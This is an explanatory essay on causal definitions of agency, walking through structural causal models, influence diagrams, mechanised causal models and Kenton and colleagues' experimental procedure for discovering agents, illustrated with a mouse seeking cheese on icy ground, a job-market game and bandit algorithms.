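# Causal definitions of agency and methods for discovering agents from data

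## Causal models, influence diagrams and policies

In economics, psychology and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in order to bring something about. Textbooks usually specify the agents from the start, such as a firm that sets its price to maximise profit or a player who picks the move most likely to win. Outside textbooks, it is often unclear which parts of a system, if any, are agents. For example, a thermostat keeps a room warm and a recommender system increases clicks on a website, but people disagree about whether either one acts in order to produce that result.

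The causal definition of agency is meant to settle such disagreements by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The team wanted the definition because safety researchers draw diagrams of AI systems to work out what those systems have an incentive to do, and a diagram with the agent in the wrong place can give the wrong answer. The definition builds on structural causal models, from the study of causation, and influence diagrams, from decision analysis.

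### Structural causal models

This section uses an example from Kenton and colleagues. A mouse stands on the middle square of a row of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Cheese lies on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Three variables describe what happens: the mouse's choice D, the position X where it ends up, and U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. For D and X, 1 means right and 0 means left.

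A structural causal model is a set of variables together with one equation for each, which computes the variable from its direct causes and some random noise. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed the standard version. It has four ingredients:

- the endogenous variables, which are the ones the modeller wants to reason about (here D, X and U);
- an exogenous variable for each of them, which stands for everything the modeller left out;
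- a function for each endogenous variable V, giving its value from its direct causes and its own exogenous variable;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take to be independent of one another.

All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables. In the mouse example, the noise term for X is the state of the ice. If the mouse keeps its grip, X = D, and if it slips, X = 1 − D. The noise term for U is the location of the cheese, and U = 1 when X matches it. Once the ice and the cheese location are fixed, D determines X and U. D needs an equation too, and since nothing so far determines how the mouse chooses, we assume for now that it tosses a fair coin.

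The causal graph has an arrow from W to V whenever the equation for V depends on W. In the mouse example, the graph is D → X → U. There is no arrow from D to U because the choice affects whether the mouse gets the cheese only through the mouse's position. A variable's parents in the graph are its direct causes, and its children are the variables it points to. The graph leaves out the numbers, so a mouse on slightly icier ground has the same graph.

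The rule for interventions makes the model causal, and more than a compact way to write down probabilities. A hard intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. Pearl writes setting X to 1 as do(X = 1), which in the mouse world means picking the mouse up and putting it on the right-hand square. Formally, the intervention replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves every other equation alone. The arrow from D to X disappears, and P(U = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 whichever way the mouse had wanted to go.

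Observing a variable and intervening on it support different inferences. If we find the coin-tossing mouse on the right-hand square, we can infer that it probably chose to go there, with P(D = 1 | X = 1) = 0.75. But we learn nothing about its choice if we put it there ourselves, so P(D = 1 | do(X = 1)) stays at 0.5.

A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with another equation instead of a constant. Scattering sand on the ice is a soft intervention on X. It might raise p from 0.75 to 0.95, so the mouse's position would still depend on its choice, but more reliably. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left is a soft intervention on U. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also allows a soft intervention to change which variables the equation depends on, and treats a hard intervention as the special case where the new equation depends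 on no other variables. Soft interventions matter more for what follows because they change how the world responds to an action while still letting the mouse choose it.

### Influence diagrams and decision rules

The coin was a stopgap, because a model of a mouse that wants cheese should leave the mouse's choice open so that we can work out which choice is best. An influence diagram does this by leaving one equation blank. Howard and Matheson described such diagrams in the 1980s as a way to help people make decisions, and Koller and Milch extended them in 2003 to games between several players. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict how a machine learning system will behave after training on some objective. They call their diagrams causal influence diagrams because they require the arrows to reflect real causal structure, which arrows in influence diagrams do not always do.

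The nodes come in three kinds. A decision node, drawn as a square, is a variable whose value an agent chooses. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, holds a number that an agent wants to be high, and an agent with several utility nodes wants their sum to be high. Every other node is a chance node, drawn as a circle. In the mouse world, D is the square, X the circle and U the diamond. When there are several agents, each agent's decision and utility nodes share a colour. Kenton and colleagues call this picture a game graph. Adding equations for all the chance and utility nodes, along with the distribution of the noise, makes it a causal game (strictly, a "structural" causal game, since it has explicit noise variables). The decision nodes have no equations yet.

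Arrows into chance and utility nodes mean what they meant before. An arrow into a decision node, called an information edge, means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. The mouse has no information edges because it can see neither the ice nor the cheese. If it could smell the cheese, the cheese's location would become a separate chance node C, with an ordinary arrow to U and an information edge to D.

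A decision rule fills the blank at a decision with a function from the agent's observations there, plus a private source of noise in case the agent wants to randomise, to an action. The original mouse observes nothing, so its decision rule is "right", "left" or a random choice between them with fixed probabilities. The mouse that smells can also go towards the smell, go away from it, or randomise among all of these rules. An agent's policy consists of the decision rules for all its decisions. Once every decision in a causal game has a rule, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model, with well-defined probabilities and interventions.

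### Which way the mouse should go

Expected utility is the average of an agent's utility over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Since U is either 1 or 0, the mouse's expected utility is its probability of getting the cheese. The mouse gets the cheese if it lands on the side it chose and the cheese is there, or if it slips and the cheese is on the other side.

| Choice | No slip, cheese on the chosen side | Slip, cheese on the other side | Expected utility |
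|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.70 |
| Left | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.30 |

So the mouse should go right. Randomising doesn't help, because a mouse that goes right with probability r gets 0.30 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1.

For arbitrary p and q, going right yields pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and going left yields p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Subtracting the second from the first gives 4pq − 2p − 2q + 1, which factorises:

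advantage of going right = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

With the numbers above, this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The sign of the product determines the best move. If p and q are both above one half, the mouse should go right. If both are below one half, it should also go right, because a mouse that usually slips should aim away from the cheese. If one is above and the other below, it should go left, and if either is exactly one half, its choice makes no difference. The best decision rule therefore depends on both the ice and the cheese, although the mouse observes neither before it moves.

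A mouse that can smell the cheese and always heads towards it succeeds whenever it doesn't slip, which happens with probability 0.75, compared with 0.70 for always going right. Everitt and colleagues call an observation material when removing its information edge lowers the best expected utility the agent can reach. The smell is material here because it raises that utility by 0.05. If the ice were so slippery that p = 0.5, the smell would add nothing.

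### More than one agent

A single agent's rational policy maximises its expected utility. When there are several agents, the best policy for each depends on the policies of the others. An agent's policy is a best response if no alternative would give that agent higher expected utility, given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others.

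Hammond and colleagues use a job market to show that a causal question about a game can have several correct answers. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university, which lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. A firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is hard-working. Getting the job is worth 5 to the worker. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 if it turns a hard worker away. In one Nash equilibrium, both types of worker go to university and the system hires only graduates. Even a lazy worker goes, because staying at home would avoid the loss of 2 but forfeit a job worth 5. In another equilibrium, neither type goes and the system hires the worker anyway. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to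 a causal question as a set, with one entry for each equilibrium that fits the question.

Nash equilibrium allows some implausible policies, so Kenton and colleagues assume subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the policies must also form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved on its own. This rules out empty threats, which are moves in an agent's policy that the agent would have no reason to carry out if the occasion arose.

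In games, unlike in ordinary causal models, the effect of an intervention can depend on whether the agents know about it. Suppose the government replaces the worker's choice with a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. If the firm knows this before it sets up its hiring system, it can't infer anything about temperament from a degree, so its best policy is to hire everyone, and Hammond and colleagues put the worker's expected payoff at 4.25. If the lottery is instead introduced after the firm has set up its system, in the equilibrium where the system rejects everyone without a degree, half the workers get the job and pay for university, for an average payoff of 3.5. The others get nothing, so the expected payoff is 1.75. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention, and the causal definition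 of agency relies heavily on this distinction.

### Who decides that a node is a decision

We have assumed so far that D is a decision. Once the mouse settles on going right, the equation D = 1 fills the blank in the causal game, which becomes an ordinary structural causal model. A wind-up toy built to roll right, on the same ice and with the same cheese, has the same model, with the same three equations, the same arrows and the same 0.70. We couldn't tell the mouse from the toy by watching them, or by moving them elsewhere, as long as the mouse had no chance to change its policy in response. The influence diagram has a square at D for the mouse, and would have a circle for the toy, because the modeller chose to draw them that way.

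In Everitt and colleagues' definition, the classification of nodes as decisions, utilities and other types is part of the input, so the conclusions their theorems give about incentives can only be as good as that classification. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an early account of the approach, recommends looking only at the structure of the interaction and leaving the exact probabilities aside. This makes the analysis quick, and researchers can do it before training the system. However, if they wrongly mark a node as a decision, the analysis gives a definite but mistaken result, with no figures that might reveal the error.

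Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume the causal model "without much justification". In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a 2022 post for a general audience, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues ask how anyone can know that such a diagram accurately models a training setup. Answering this for the mouse and the toy would require an experiment in which the two behave differently.

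## Agents as systems whose policy would adapt

We can distinguish the mouse from the toy by moving the cheese. Suppose we put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and make sure the mouse knows. The payoffs swap, so going left now yields 0.70 and going right yields 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese changes its decision rule from "right" to "left" and still succeeds 70% of the time. The toy keeps rolling right, because its spring doesn't depend on where the cheese is, and its success rate drops to 30%.

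Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on the fact that the mouse, unlike the toy, would change its policy if its choices had different effects. Nobody has to move the cheese for the mouse to be an agent. A mouse that spends its whole life with the cheese on the right, and so behaves exactly like the toy, is still an agent if it would have gone left had the cheese been there.

### Moved by reasons

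The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we can usefully understand some systems by treating them as trying to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues take from him the idea that an agent's reasons influence what it does. A firm, for example, sets a certain price because it wants profit and expects that price to bring in the most. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a purpose-built plug would, but it isn't that size because it would block the pipe.

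We can tell the firm from the rock by changing the consequences. If customers become more sensitive to price and the firm finds out, it will probably set a different price. If someone widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size and the water gets past. We don't need to settle whether the firm literally expects anything to apply this test. Kenton and colleagues put words such as "knew" in quotation marks when they describe agents, and the definition refers only to policies and the effects of actions.

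Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby had a similar idea in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. They described systems whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as an alternative to Dennett's and the cyberneticists' accounts or as a more precise version of them, depending on how one interprets the originals. The causal definition also agrees with decision theory, where an agent picks the policy that best serves its objective. But a decision theorist has to know at the start who is deciding and what they want, whereas the causal definition is meant to help us find out.

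A system's behaviour can change while its policy stays the same. If the toy had a sensor that steered it towards the smell of cheese, it would go left whenever the cheese was on the left, but its policy would always be to head for the smell. Suppose the floor then became so slippery that p fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A mouse that could smell the cheese and knew about the ice should change its policy and head away from the smell, since it would usually slip to the opposite side. It would then succeed 75% of the time. The toy would keep its policy of steering towards the smell and succeed 25% of the time.

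A system's failure to adapt to a change does not by itself show that it isn't an agent, because its current policy may still be the best one. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still yields 0.55 against 0.45 for going left, so a perfectly informed mouse would still go right. If p is exactly 0.5, no change to the cheese gives the mouse a reason to change its policy. Showing that a system is not an agent therefore requires testing changes that would make another policy better, and choosing those changes requires some idea of what the system's goals might be.

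The way a system adapts can also show which of its effects it is trying to bring about. Suppose a shop's low prices bring in customers and also fill the nearby streets with traffic. The shop would change its prices if they stopped bringing in customers, but not if a new road meant they no longer caused traffic (assuming the traffic never bothered its customers). So the shop is trying to attract customers, and the traffic is a side effect. Kenton and colleagues propose counterfactual adaptation as a general test for this kind of directed influence.

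The causal test for agency is fairly easy to pass. A mouse can pass it with very little self-awareness, planning or coherence, which Richard Ngo's 2020 account, cited by Kenton and colleagues for comparison, includes among the properties of goal-directed systems. People pass easily because we can usually tell them what has changed. Thermostats and trained programs with frozen policies are harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether we count their designers or their training as part of the system.

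### Mechanised causal models

The ordinary structural causal model of the mouse world builds the numbers p and q and the rule "go right" into its equations, so no arrow can show that one of them depends on another. A mechanised structural causal model turns all three into variables. Every object-level variable V gets exactly one mechanism variable, Ṽ, which determines how V depends on its object-level parents. In the mouse world, X̃ is the ice (p), Ũ is the location of the cheese (q) and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule.

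The graph can then contain three sorts of arrow:

- arrows between object-level variables, here D → X → U as before;
- an arrow from each mechanism to the variable it governs, such as D̃ → D;
- arrows between mechanisms, here X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃.

The arrows between mechanisms show that the mouse would choose another decision rule if the ice or the cheese were different. The toy's graph has no such arrows, so the two systems' graphs differ once the mechanisms are included, although they are identical with only D, X and U.

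Kenton and colleagues therefore define a decision as a variable whose mechanism responds to the mechanism of something the system values for its own sake, and a utility as the thing it values. They call the arrow between the two mechanisms a terminal edge. An agent is a set of decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect. For the mouse, D is a decision and U is a utility. X is neither, because the mouse values its position only as a way of getting cheese.

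Drawing arrows between mechanisms goes against a common assumption in research on causation, that the mechanisms in a system are independent of one another. In the standard example, the physical law that links a place's altitude to its temperature is the same in flat and mountainous countries, and levelling a mountain range wouldn't change it. The assumption works well for physics, but an agent's decision rule breaks it, because the rule depends on how the rest of the system works. Under the causal definition, that dependence is the sign that an agent is present.

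Hammond and colleagues had developed a closely related model, the mechanised game, in which the modeller labels the decisions and utilities in advance and arrows between mechanisms can only point to decision rules. Kenton and colleagues dropped the labels because they wanted to infer them from experiments.

Both teams forbid cycles among the object-level variables but allow them among the mechanisms. In the job market example, whether university is worthwhile for the worker depends on the firm's hiring rule. The best hiring rule depends on which workers go to university, since that determines what a degree reveals about temperament. Each decision rule therefore has an arrow to the other, which forms a cycle. The object-level decisions don't form one, because each worker chooses whether to go to university before the firm decides.

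A cycle of equations may have one solution, several or none. Hammond and colleagues handle this by giving each decision a rationality relation, which specifies the decision rules that are acceptable given all the other mechanisms. The relation can require a best response or allow any policy close enough to the best. The possible outcomes of the game are the combinations of policies that satisfy every relation. In the job market, these include the equilibrium where everyone goes to university and the one where nobody does. Kenton and colleagues make the simpler assumption that there is exactly one solution under every intervention. This works for the mouse, but to apply it to the job market we would first need a way to decide which equilibrium the worker and the firm reach.

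### What the agent knows about

Policies can respond to an intervention on a mechanism variable. Because there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃, setting Ũ to 0.1 makes the mouse switch to "left", and it gets the cheese with probability 0.70. An object-level intervention leaves all the mechanisms unchanged. Suppose the cheese is normally on the right and the mouse has settled on going right, but we put the cheese on the left for one night. The mouse still tries to go right and gets the cheese only if it slips, which has probability 0.25.

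Mechanism and object-level interventions correspond to the pre-policy and post-policy interventions that Hammond and colleagues distinguished in their job market example. To calculate the effect of a mechanism intervention, we change the game and then work out what rational agents would do in it. For an object-level intervention, we work out the policies in the original game before changing it. If the graph includes mechanisms, we can do both calculations in one model.

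Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the true value of every parameter in the game, so an intervention is visible either to everyone before they choose or to nobody. This is rarely true of real groups. The worker might have another job offer that the firm hasn't heard of, while the firm has new hiring quotas that it keeps from the worker. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) allow each agent to know about a different subset of the interventions. They prove that such a situation can always be rewritten as an ordered series of simple changes. We apply the changes that one group of agents knows about, work out the rational policies, fix that group's policies, and then move on to the next changes. A later change may cancel an earlier one, so an agent can end up choosing its policy for a different game from the one that is played.

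They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each either cooperate by staying silent or defect. If both cooperate, they serve one year each, and if both defect, they serve two. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years between them.

Now suppose somebody tells Alice that both prisoners will go free if both cooperate, but withdraws the offer before Bob chooses. Under the terms Alice has heard, there are two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Mishra and colleagues suppose that she picks between them at random. Bob knows only the original terms, so he defects. Half the time they serve four years in total, and half the time Alice alone serves five, which raises the average total from 4 years to 4.5.

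The example depends on Alice's beliefs about Bob as well as about the terms. If she realised that he hadn't heard the offer, she would expect him to defect and would do the same. The example also shows how an experimenter could miss an agent. Bob is just as much an agent as Alice, but only her policy responds to the offer. His behaviour stays the same, like the rock's, only because nobody told him about it.

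### Awareness through repetition

We can inform a person by talking to them, but it is less clear what it means for a mouse to be "aware" that the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues answer by imagining the mouse being put in the same three squares repeatedly. It can adjust its decision rule between episodes, using only what happened in earlier ones.

In this setting, a mechanism intervention is a change made in every episode. If the cheese is on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that keeps going right will find it 30% of the time. If the mouse occasionally tries the left, it will learn that the left works better. Once its behavior has settled, we can measure its decision rule by watching which way it goes over many more episodes (strictly, infinitely many). An object-level intervention is a change to one episode after the mouse has settled. We assume the mouse learns only from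 earlier episodes, so it can't adapt to that change.

So "aware" here means only that the system has had the chance to learn about the change, which an experimenter can arrange. But if the mouse hasn't adapted after a hundred nights, it may be a slow learner, or it may be a machine with fixed behaviour that only looks like an agent. Kenton and colleagues' method finds a decision only when the agent's policy can respond to the way the experimenter makes the change, and a negative result doesn't show whether it could.

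Their appendix shows how repetition produces an arrow between mechanisms. The example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In each round the algorithm chooses an arm, X, and receives a reward, U. Two rounds are enough for the derivation:

1. Draw the rounds separately, with X¹ → U¹ for the first and X² → U² for the second.
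2. Add a mechanism for each variable. X̃¹ and X̃² are the algorithm's policies in the two rounds, and Ũ¹ and Ũ² determine how well each arm pays. The algorithm learns from experience, so its second policy depends on which arm it chose first and what it received. This means that X¹ and U¹ both have arrows to X̃².
3. Remove X¹ and U¹ from the graph by averaging over their possible values, which statisticians call marginalising. The path from Ũ¹ through U¹ to X̃² becomes a direct arrow from Ũ¹ to X̃².
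4. Merge the two rounds, so that X̃¹ and X̃² become a single X̃ and Ũ¹ and Ũ² become a single Ũ. Observing the merged X̃ means observing the policy in the second round, while intervening on it means setting the policy in both rounds.

The remaining graph is X → U, with an arrow from Ũ to X̃. The reward mechanism now influences the policy, as it did for the mouse, and Kenton and colleagues' method marks X as a decision and U as a utility.

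A simple algorithm illustrates the third step. It chooses arm A first, then stays with A if it gives a reward and switches to arm B otherwise. If A gives a reward 80% of the time, the algorithm chooses A in the second round with probability 0.8. If we cut A's reward rate to 20%, that probability falls to 0.2. Someone who saw only A's reward rate and the second choice, and not the reward that connects them, would still find that the rate affects the choice.

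This algorithm doesn't count as an agent under the full definition, because it would keep switching after every loss even if both arms always gave the same reward. A learner that tries both arms many times and changes its settled choice only when the other arm is better would count. The arrow comes from repetition, but its existence isn't enough to show that the system is pursuing the reward.

### Changing policy within an episode

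Repetition also lets us sort the variables. Object-level variables vary within an episode, while mechanisms stay fixed during an episode but can change between episodes. But reflective agents sometimes change their policy during an episode. A poker player who sees her opponent make one strange bet might conclude that he bluffs far more than she had thought, and play the rest of the hand differently. Her opponent might know this and make the bet to provoke that change. The bet is an object-level variable and her policy is a mechanism, so the graph seems to need an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. Mechanised models don't allow such arrows, and Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure returns an error if it finds one.

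One reply is that the poker player never changed her policy. A policy can depend on what the agent observes, and hers might have been "play cautiously unless he makes a strange bet, and then play aggressively". If we add the bet to the graph as something she observes, the two levels are separate again. This is the usual way to model poker, and I think it works whenever we can list in advance the events that might change someone's mind.

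But the same move can redescribe any adaptation as a fixed policy. The mouse that learns to go left could have been following a single policy all along, going wherever the cheese had turned up most often. If we treat its whole life as one episode, its learning becomes a response to observations and its policy never changes. The distinction between a mechanism and an object-level variable therefore depends on how we divide time into episodes.

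Another option is to use mechanism interventions at different timescales, which *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) suggests as a way to measure how quickly an agent adapts. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. If the poker player takes a few minutes to revise her strategy, we can treat each bet as an episode instead of each hand. This helps only if her policy stays fixed for some period, so it doesn't help with an agent that might reconsider at any moment.

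The repeated-game reading fits systems that learn only between episodes. It fits a bandit algorithm best, because the programmer decides when the algorithm updates. People can also learn during an episode, so for them the reading is an idealisation, and sometimes a poor one. This is a bigger problem for the details of the graph than for the basic idea of agency. A player who can change her policy in the middle of a hand will also change it if the rules of poker change permanently, so we would still see her adapt. But we could no longer be sure that an intervention on a single episode leaves her policy unchanged, which we need in order to work out which object-level variables affect which others.

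### The future influencing the past

Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2021 that agents are ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future. Kenton and colleagues point out that their graph of the mouse has this structure. Within an episode, influence runs forwards in time from the choice to the position to the cheese (D → X → U). The arrows between mechanisms run the other way, from the cheese and the ice back to the decision rule (Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃).

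MacDermott and colleagues call this feedback "backwards causality" and illustrate it with Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes his grass green. If someone replaces his grass with a type that needs less water, he may water it less. He waters the grass before it turns green, but the way it responds to water explains why he waters it.

Causes still come before their effects here. In the two-round bandit, every arrow runs forwards in time, including the one from the first reward to the second policy. The arrow from reward to policy appears to run backwards only when we merge the rounds and treat the reward the algorithm learned from and the reward it is about to receive as one variable. An agent that plans can adapt without earlier rounds, because it can predict what its action will do. That case is closer to Garrabrant's description, since the agent uses its model of the future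 where the bandit algorithm uses past rewards.

Alex Flint's 2020 account starts from the whole system instead of the agent. He defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. The mouse, the ice and the cheese form such a system, since they usually end up with the mouse on the same square as the cheese. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also fits the definition. Kenton and colleagues call the proposal insightful but object that it doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment.

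Flint also suggests that some optimising systems are redirectable, meaning roughly that changing part of them could make them head for a different target. Kenton and colleagues doubt that redirectability would identify the decisions in a causal graph, because an intervention on almost any variable changes where the system ends up. In the mouse world, we could change the outcome by turning the mouse round, salting the ice or moving the cheese. Adaptation is more selective, because the mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice and the cheese, but the slipperiness of the ice doesn't respond to the mouse's decision.

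## Discovering the graph by experiment

We drew the mouse's graph already knowing what the mouse wants. An experimenter who meets an unfamiliar system has to work out the graph from how the system responds. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for this, Algorithm 1. The experimenter starts with a list of variables and a way to measure and set each of them. She first finds the arrows, then works out which arrows between mechanisms are terminal edges, which mark something the system values for its own sake. A separate procedure, Algorithm 2, turns the finished graph into an influence diagram.

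### One variable at a time

To find out whether W directly affects V, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, sets W to one value and then another, and compares the distributions of V. If they differ, she draws an arrow from W to V. If they match, she fixes the other variables at different values and tries again, leaving the arrow out only if the distribution of V never changes. She does this for every ordered pair of variables. Kenton and colleagues call the method leave-one-out discovery.

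Holding the other variables fixed separates direct effects from indirect ones. In the original mouse world, the mouse's choice D affects U. But if the experimenter puts the mouse on the right-hand square whatever it chose, its choice no longer changes how often it gets the cheese, so she draws no arrow from D to U.

*Discovering Agents* proves that this method always returns the correct graph (Lemma 1). The proof takes one line because the method follows the definition of an arrow. An arrow from W to V means that the equation for V depends on W. Once the experimenter has set every variable except V, the only original equation left is the one for V, so any response of V to W must come through that equation.

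The same reasoning works when variables affect each other in a cycle, as the worker's and the firm's decision rules do in the job market. If we fix the firm's rule at "hire only graduates", a hard worker gains 4 by going to university and nothing by staying at home. If we change the firm's rule to "hire everyone", the worker still gains 4 by going to university but now gains 5 by staying at home. The worker's rule therefore changes, so we draw an arrow from the firm's rule to the worker's.

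To test for the arrow in the other direction, we fix the worker's rule and see how the firm responds. If neither type of worker goes to university, the firm gains 0.5 on average by hiring someone without a degree and loses 0.5 by turning them away. If only hard workers go, everyone without a degree is lazy, so the firm should turn them away. The game has several equilibria, but that doesn't matter here because we never let both rules adjust at once.

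The lemma has a small gap. Suppose the ice is so slippery that p = 0.5. The equation for X still depends on D, but half the time the mouse lands on the right, whichever way it chose, so the two distributions match and we miss the arrow. The lemma is true only if "depends on" means that the distribution of V changes under at least one setting of the other variables. We find the arrow if we vary the ice, because at any other value of p the choice affects where the mouse tends to land.

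### Testing what the system values

The experimenter applies leave-one-out discovery to the object-level variables and their mechanisms together. In the mouse example, she finds arrows from both the ice and the cheese to the decision rule. The two arrows look alike, and she needs further experiments to find out which is terminal.

These experiments use what Kenton and colleagues call structural mechanism interventions, which make a variable stop depending on its object-level parents. Formally, an intervention that sets Ṽ to ṽ is structural if

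P(V | parents of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = P(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ))

For example, we could install a conveyor belt that carries the mouse to the right-hand square whichever way it tries to go. The mouse's position X would then no longer depend on its choice D. Or we could put cheese on both squares, so that U no longer depends on X. In both cases we would make the change every night, so that the mouse has time to adapt.

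To cut off a variable's effects, we apply a structural mechanism intervention to each of its children. Suppose leave-one-out discovery has found an arrow W̃ → Ṽ, where W might be a goal and V might be a decision that serves it. The arrow is terminal if it passes two tests:

- when we cut off W's effects, Ṽ still responds to changes in W̃;
- when we cut off V's effects, Ṽ no longer responds to changes in W̃.

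If the system still adapts to changes in W when W affects nothing else, it must value W for itself. The second test checks whether the system adapts because of V's effects. If it keeps responding when V has no effects, it cannot be using V to achieve something.

Put together, Algorithm 1 has five steps:

1. Run leave-one-out discovery on all the variables.
2. Sort the arrows into those between object-level variables, those between mechanisms, and those from a mechanism to an object-level variable. Stop with an error if there is an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, or if any object-level variable doesn't have exactly one mechanism pointing to it.
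3. For each arrow W̃ → Ṽ between mechanisms, cut W off from its children, hold the other mechanisms fixed and vary W̃. If Ṽ responds under any way of making the cut, label the arrow terminal.
4. For the same arrow, cut V off from its children instead and vary W̃ again. If Ṽ responds under any way of making this cut, remove the label.
5. Return the graph with its labels.

According to Lemma 2, these steps give the correct graph with the correct labels. Its proof is also one line long. Steps 1 and 2 check the definition of a mechanised model, and steps 3 and 4 check the definition of a terminal edge, so with perfect data the experimenter can't get the wrong answer. The lemma assumes that she has the exact distribution of every variable under every intervention and that she can make a structural mechanism intervention on each variable, and all the practical difficulty is in meeting these two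 assumptions.

### The mouse and the toy

We can run the whole procedure on the mouse if we limit ourselves to deterministic mechanisms. X depends only on D, and both have two values, so X has four possible mechanisms: the mouse never slips, it always slips, a belt carries it right, or a belt carries it left. U also has four, depending on whether we put cheese on the right, the left, both sides or neither. In each of the sixteen combinations, the mouse has a best choice unless its choice makes no difference.

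| | Never slips | Always slips | Belt to the right | Belt to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the right | Right | Left | No difference | No difference |
| Cheese on the left | Left | Right | No difference | No difference |
| Cheese on both sides | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| No cheese | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |

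Suppose the mouse always goes right when its choice makes no difference. When it never slips, moving the cheese from right to left changes its decision rule, which gives the arrow Ũ → D̃. When the cheese is on the right, changing the ice so that the mouse always slips instead of never slipping also changes the mouse's decision rule, which gives X̃ → D̃.

To test Ũ → D̃, we first cut off the effects of U. U has no effects, so the mouse still responds to where we put the cheese. Then we cut off the effects of D by switching on a belt. The mouse now goes right wherever we put the cheese, so the response vanishes and the arrow is terminal. To test X̃ → D̃, we cut off the effects of X by putting cheese on both sides or on neither. The mouse then goes right whatever we do to the ice, so the arrow fails the first test and is not terminal. The mouse therefore values its position only as a means.

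The wind-up toy goes right in all sixteen cells. Leave-one-out discovery finds no arrows between its mechanisms, so there is nothing to label.

The second test excludes the simple bandit algorithm that switches arms after every loss. The algorithm passes the first test because its second choice responds to the reward rate and the reward has no further effects. But when both arms have the same reward rate, its second choice still depends on what that rate is, so we remove the label.

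But the second test is also very strict. A hungry mouse that leans towards the smell of cheese even while a belt carries it the other way would fail, because its decision rule responds to the cheese when its choice has no effect. The procedure would not count this mouse as an agent, even if it adapted perfectly whenever its choice mattered. Kenton and colleagues rule such habits out by assuming that an agent never changes its rule without something to gain. Real animals and people have many such habits, so an experimenter would probably want a less strict test that measures how much of the response disappears when the choice stops mattering.

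### What the experiments cost

Even the mouse world requires many experiments. To fully test just one arrow, Ũ → D̃, we have to try every combination of the other four variables, D, X, U and X̃. The first three have two values each and X̃ has four, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations. For each one we try all four settings of Ũ, so we need 128 distributions of the mouse's decision rule.

The same 128 settings also test the other four possible arrows into D̃. Repeating the test for all six variables takes 640 distributions and covers all 30 possible arrows. If we assume that nothing we do on a single night affects the mouse's policy, we can stop varying D, X and U when we test arrows between mechanisms, which reduces the 128 settings to the sixteen cells of the table. But step 2 was supposed to check this assumption, among other things.

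Finding an arrow takes far fewer tests than ruling one out. Two well-chosen settings are enough to show that the mouse responds to the cheese, because we can stop as soon as we see a difference. To show that the toy doesn't respond to it, we have to test all 128 settings.

A live mouse has to learn again for each setting. If it needs a hundred nights to settle, 128 settings take 12,800 nights, or about 35 years. The sixteen cells alone take more than four years, which is longer than most mice live. We could use many similar mice in parallel, but we would then be studying mice in general rather than this mouse. A machine learning system that adapts only during training has to be retrained for each setting. Kenton and colleagues expect the automatic version of their method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, such as in software simulations.

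The number of distributions needed also grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose the mouse can smell where the cheese is, and we add the cheese's location C as a separate object-level variable. U then depends on both X and C, so it has sixteen possible deterministic mechanisms instead of four. The full test of Ũ → D̃ now needs 2,048 distributions, which is sixteen settings of the four object-level variables times four settings of X̃, two of C̃ and sixteen of Ũ. In general, a two-valued variable with k two-valued parents has 2^(2^k) deterministic mechanisms, which is 256 for three parents and 65,536 for four.

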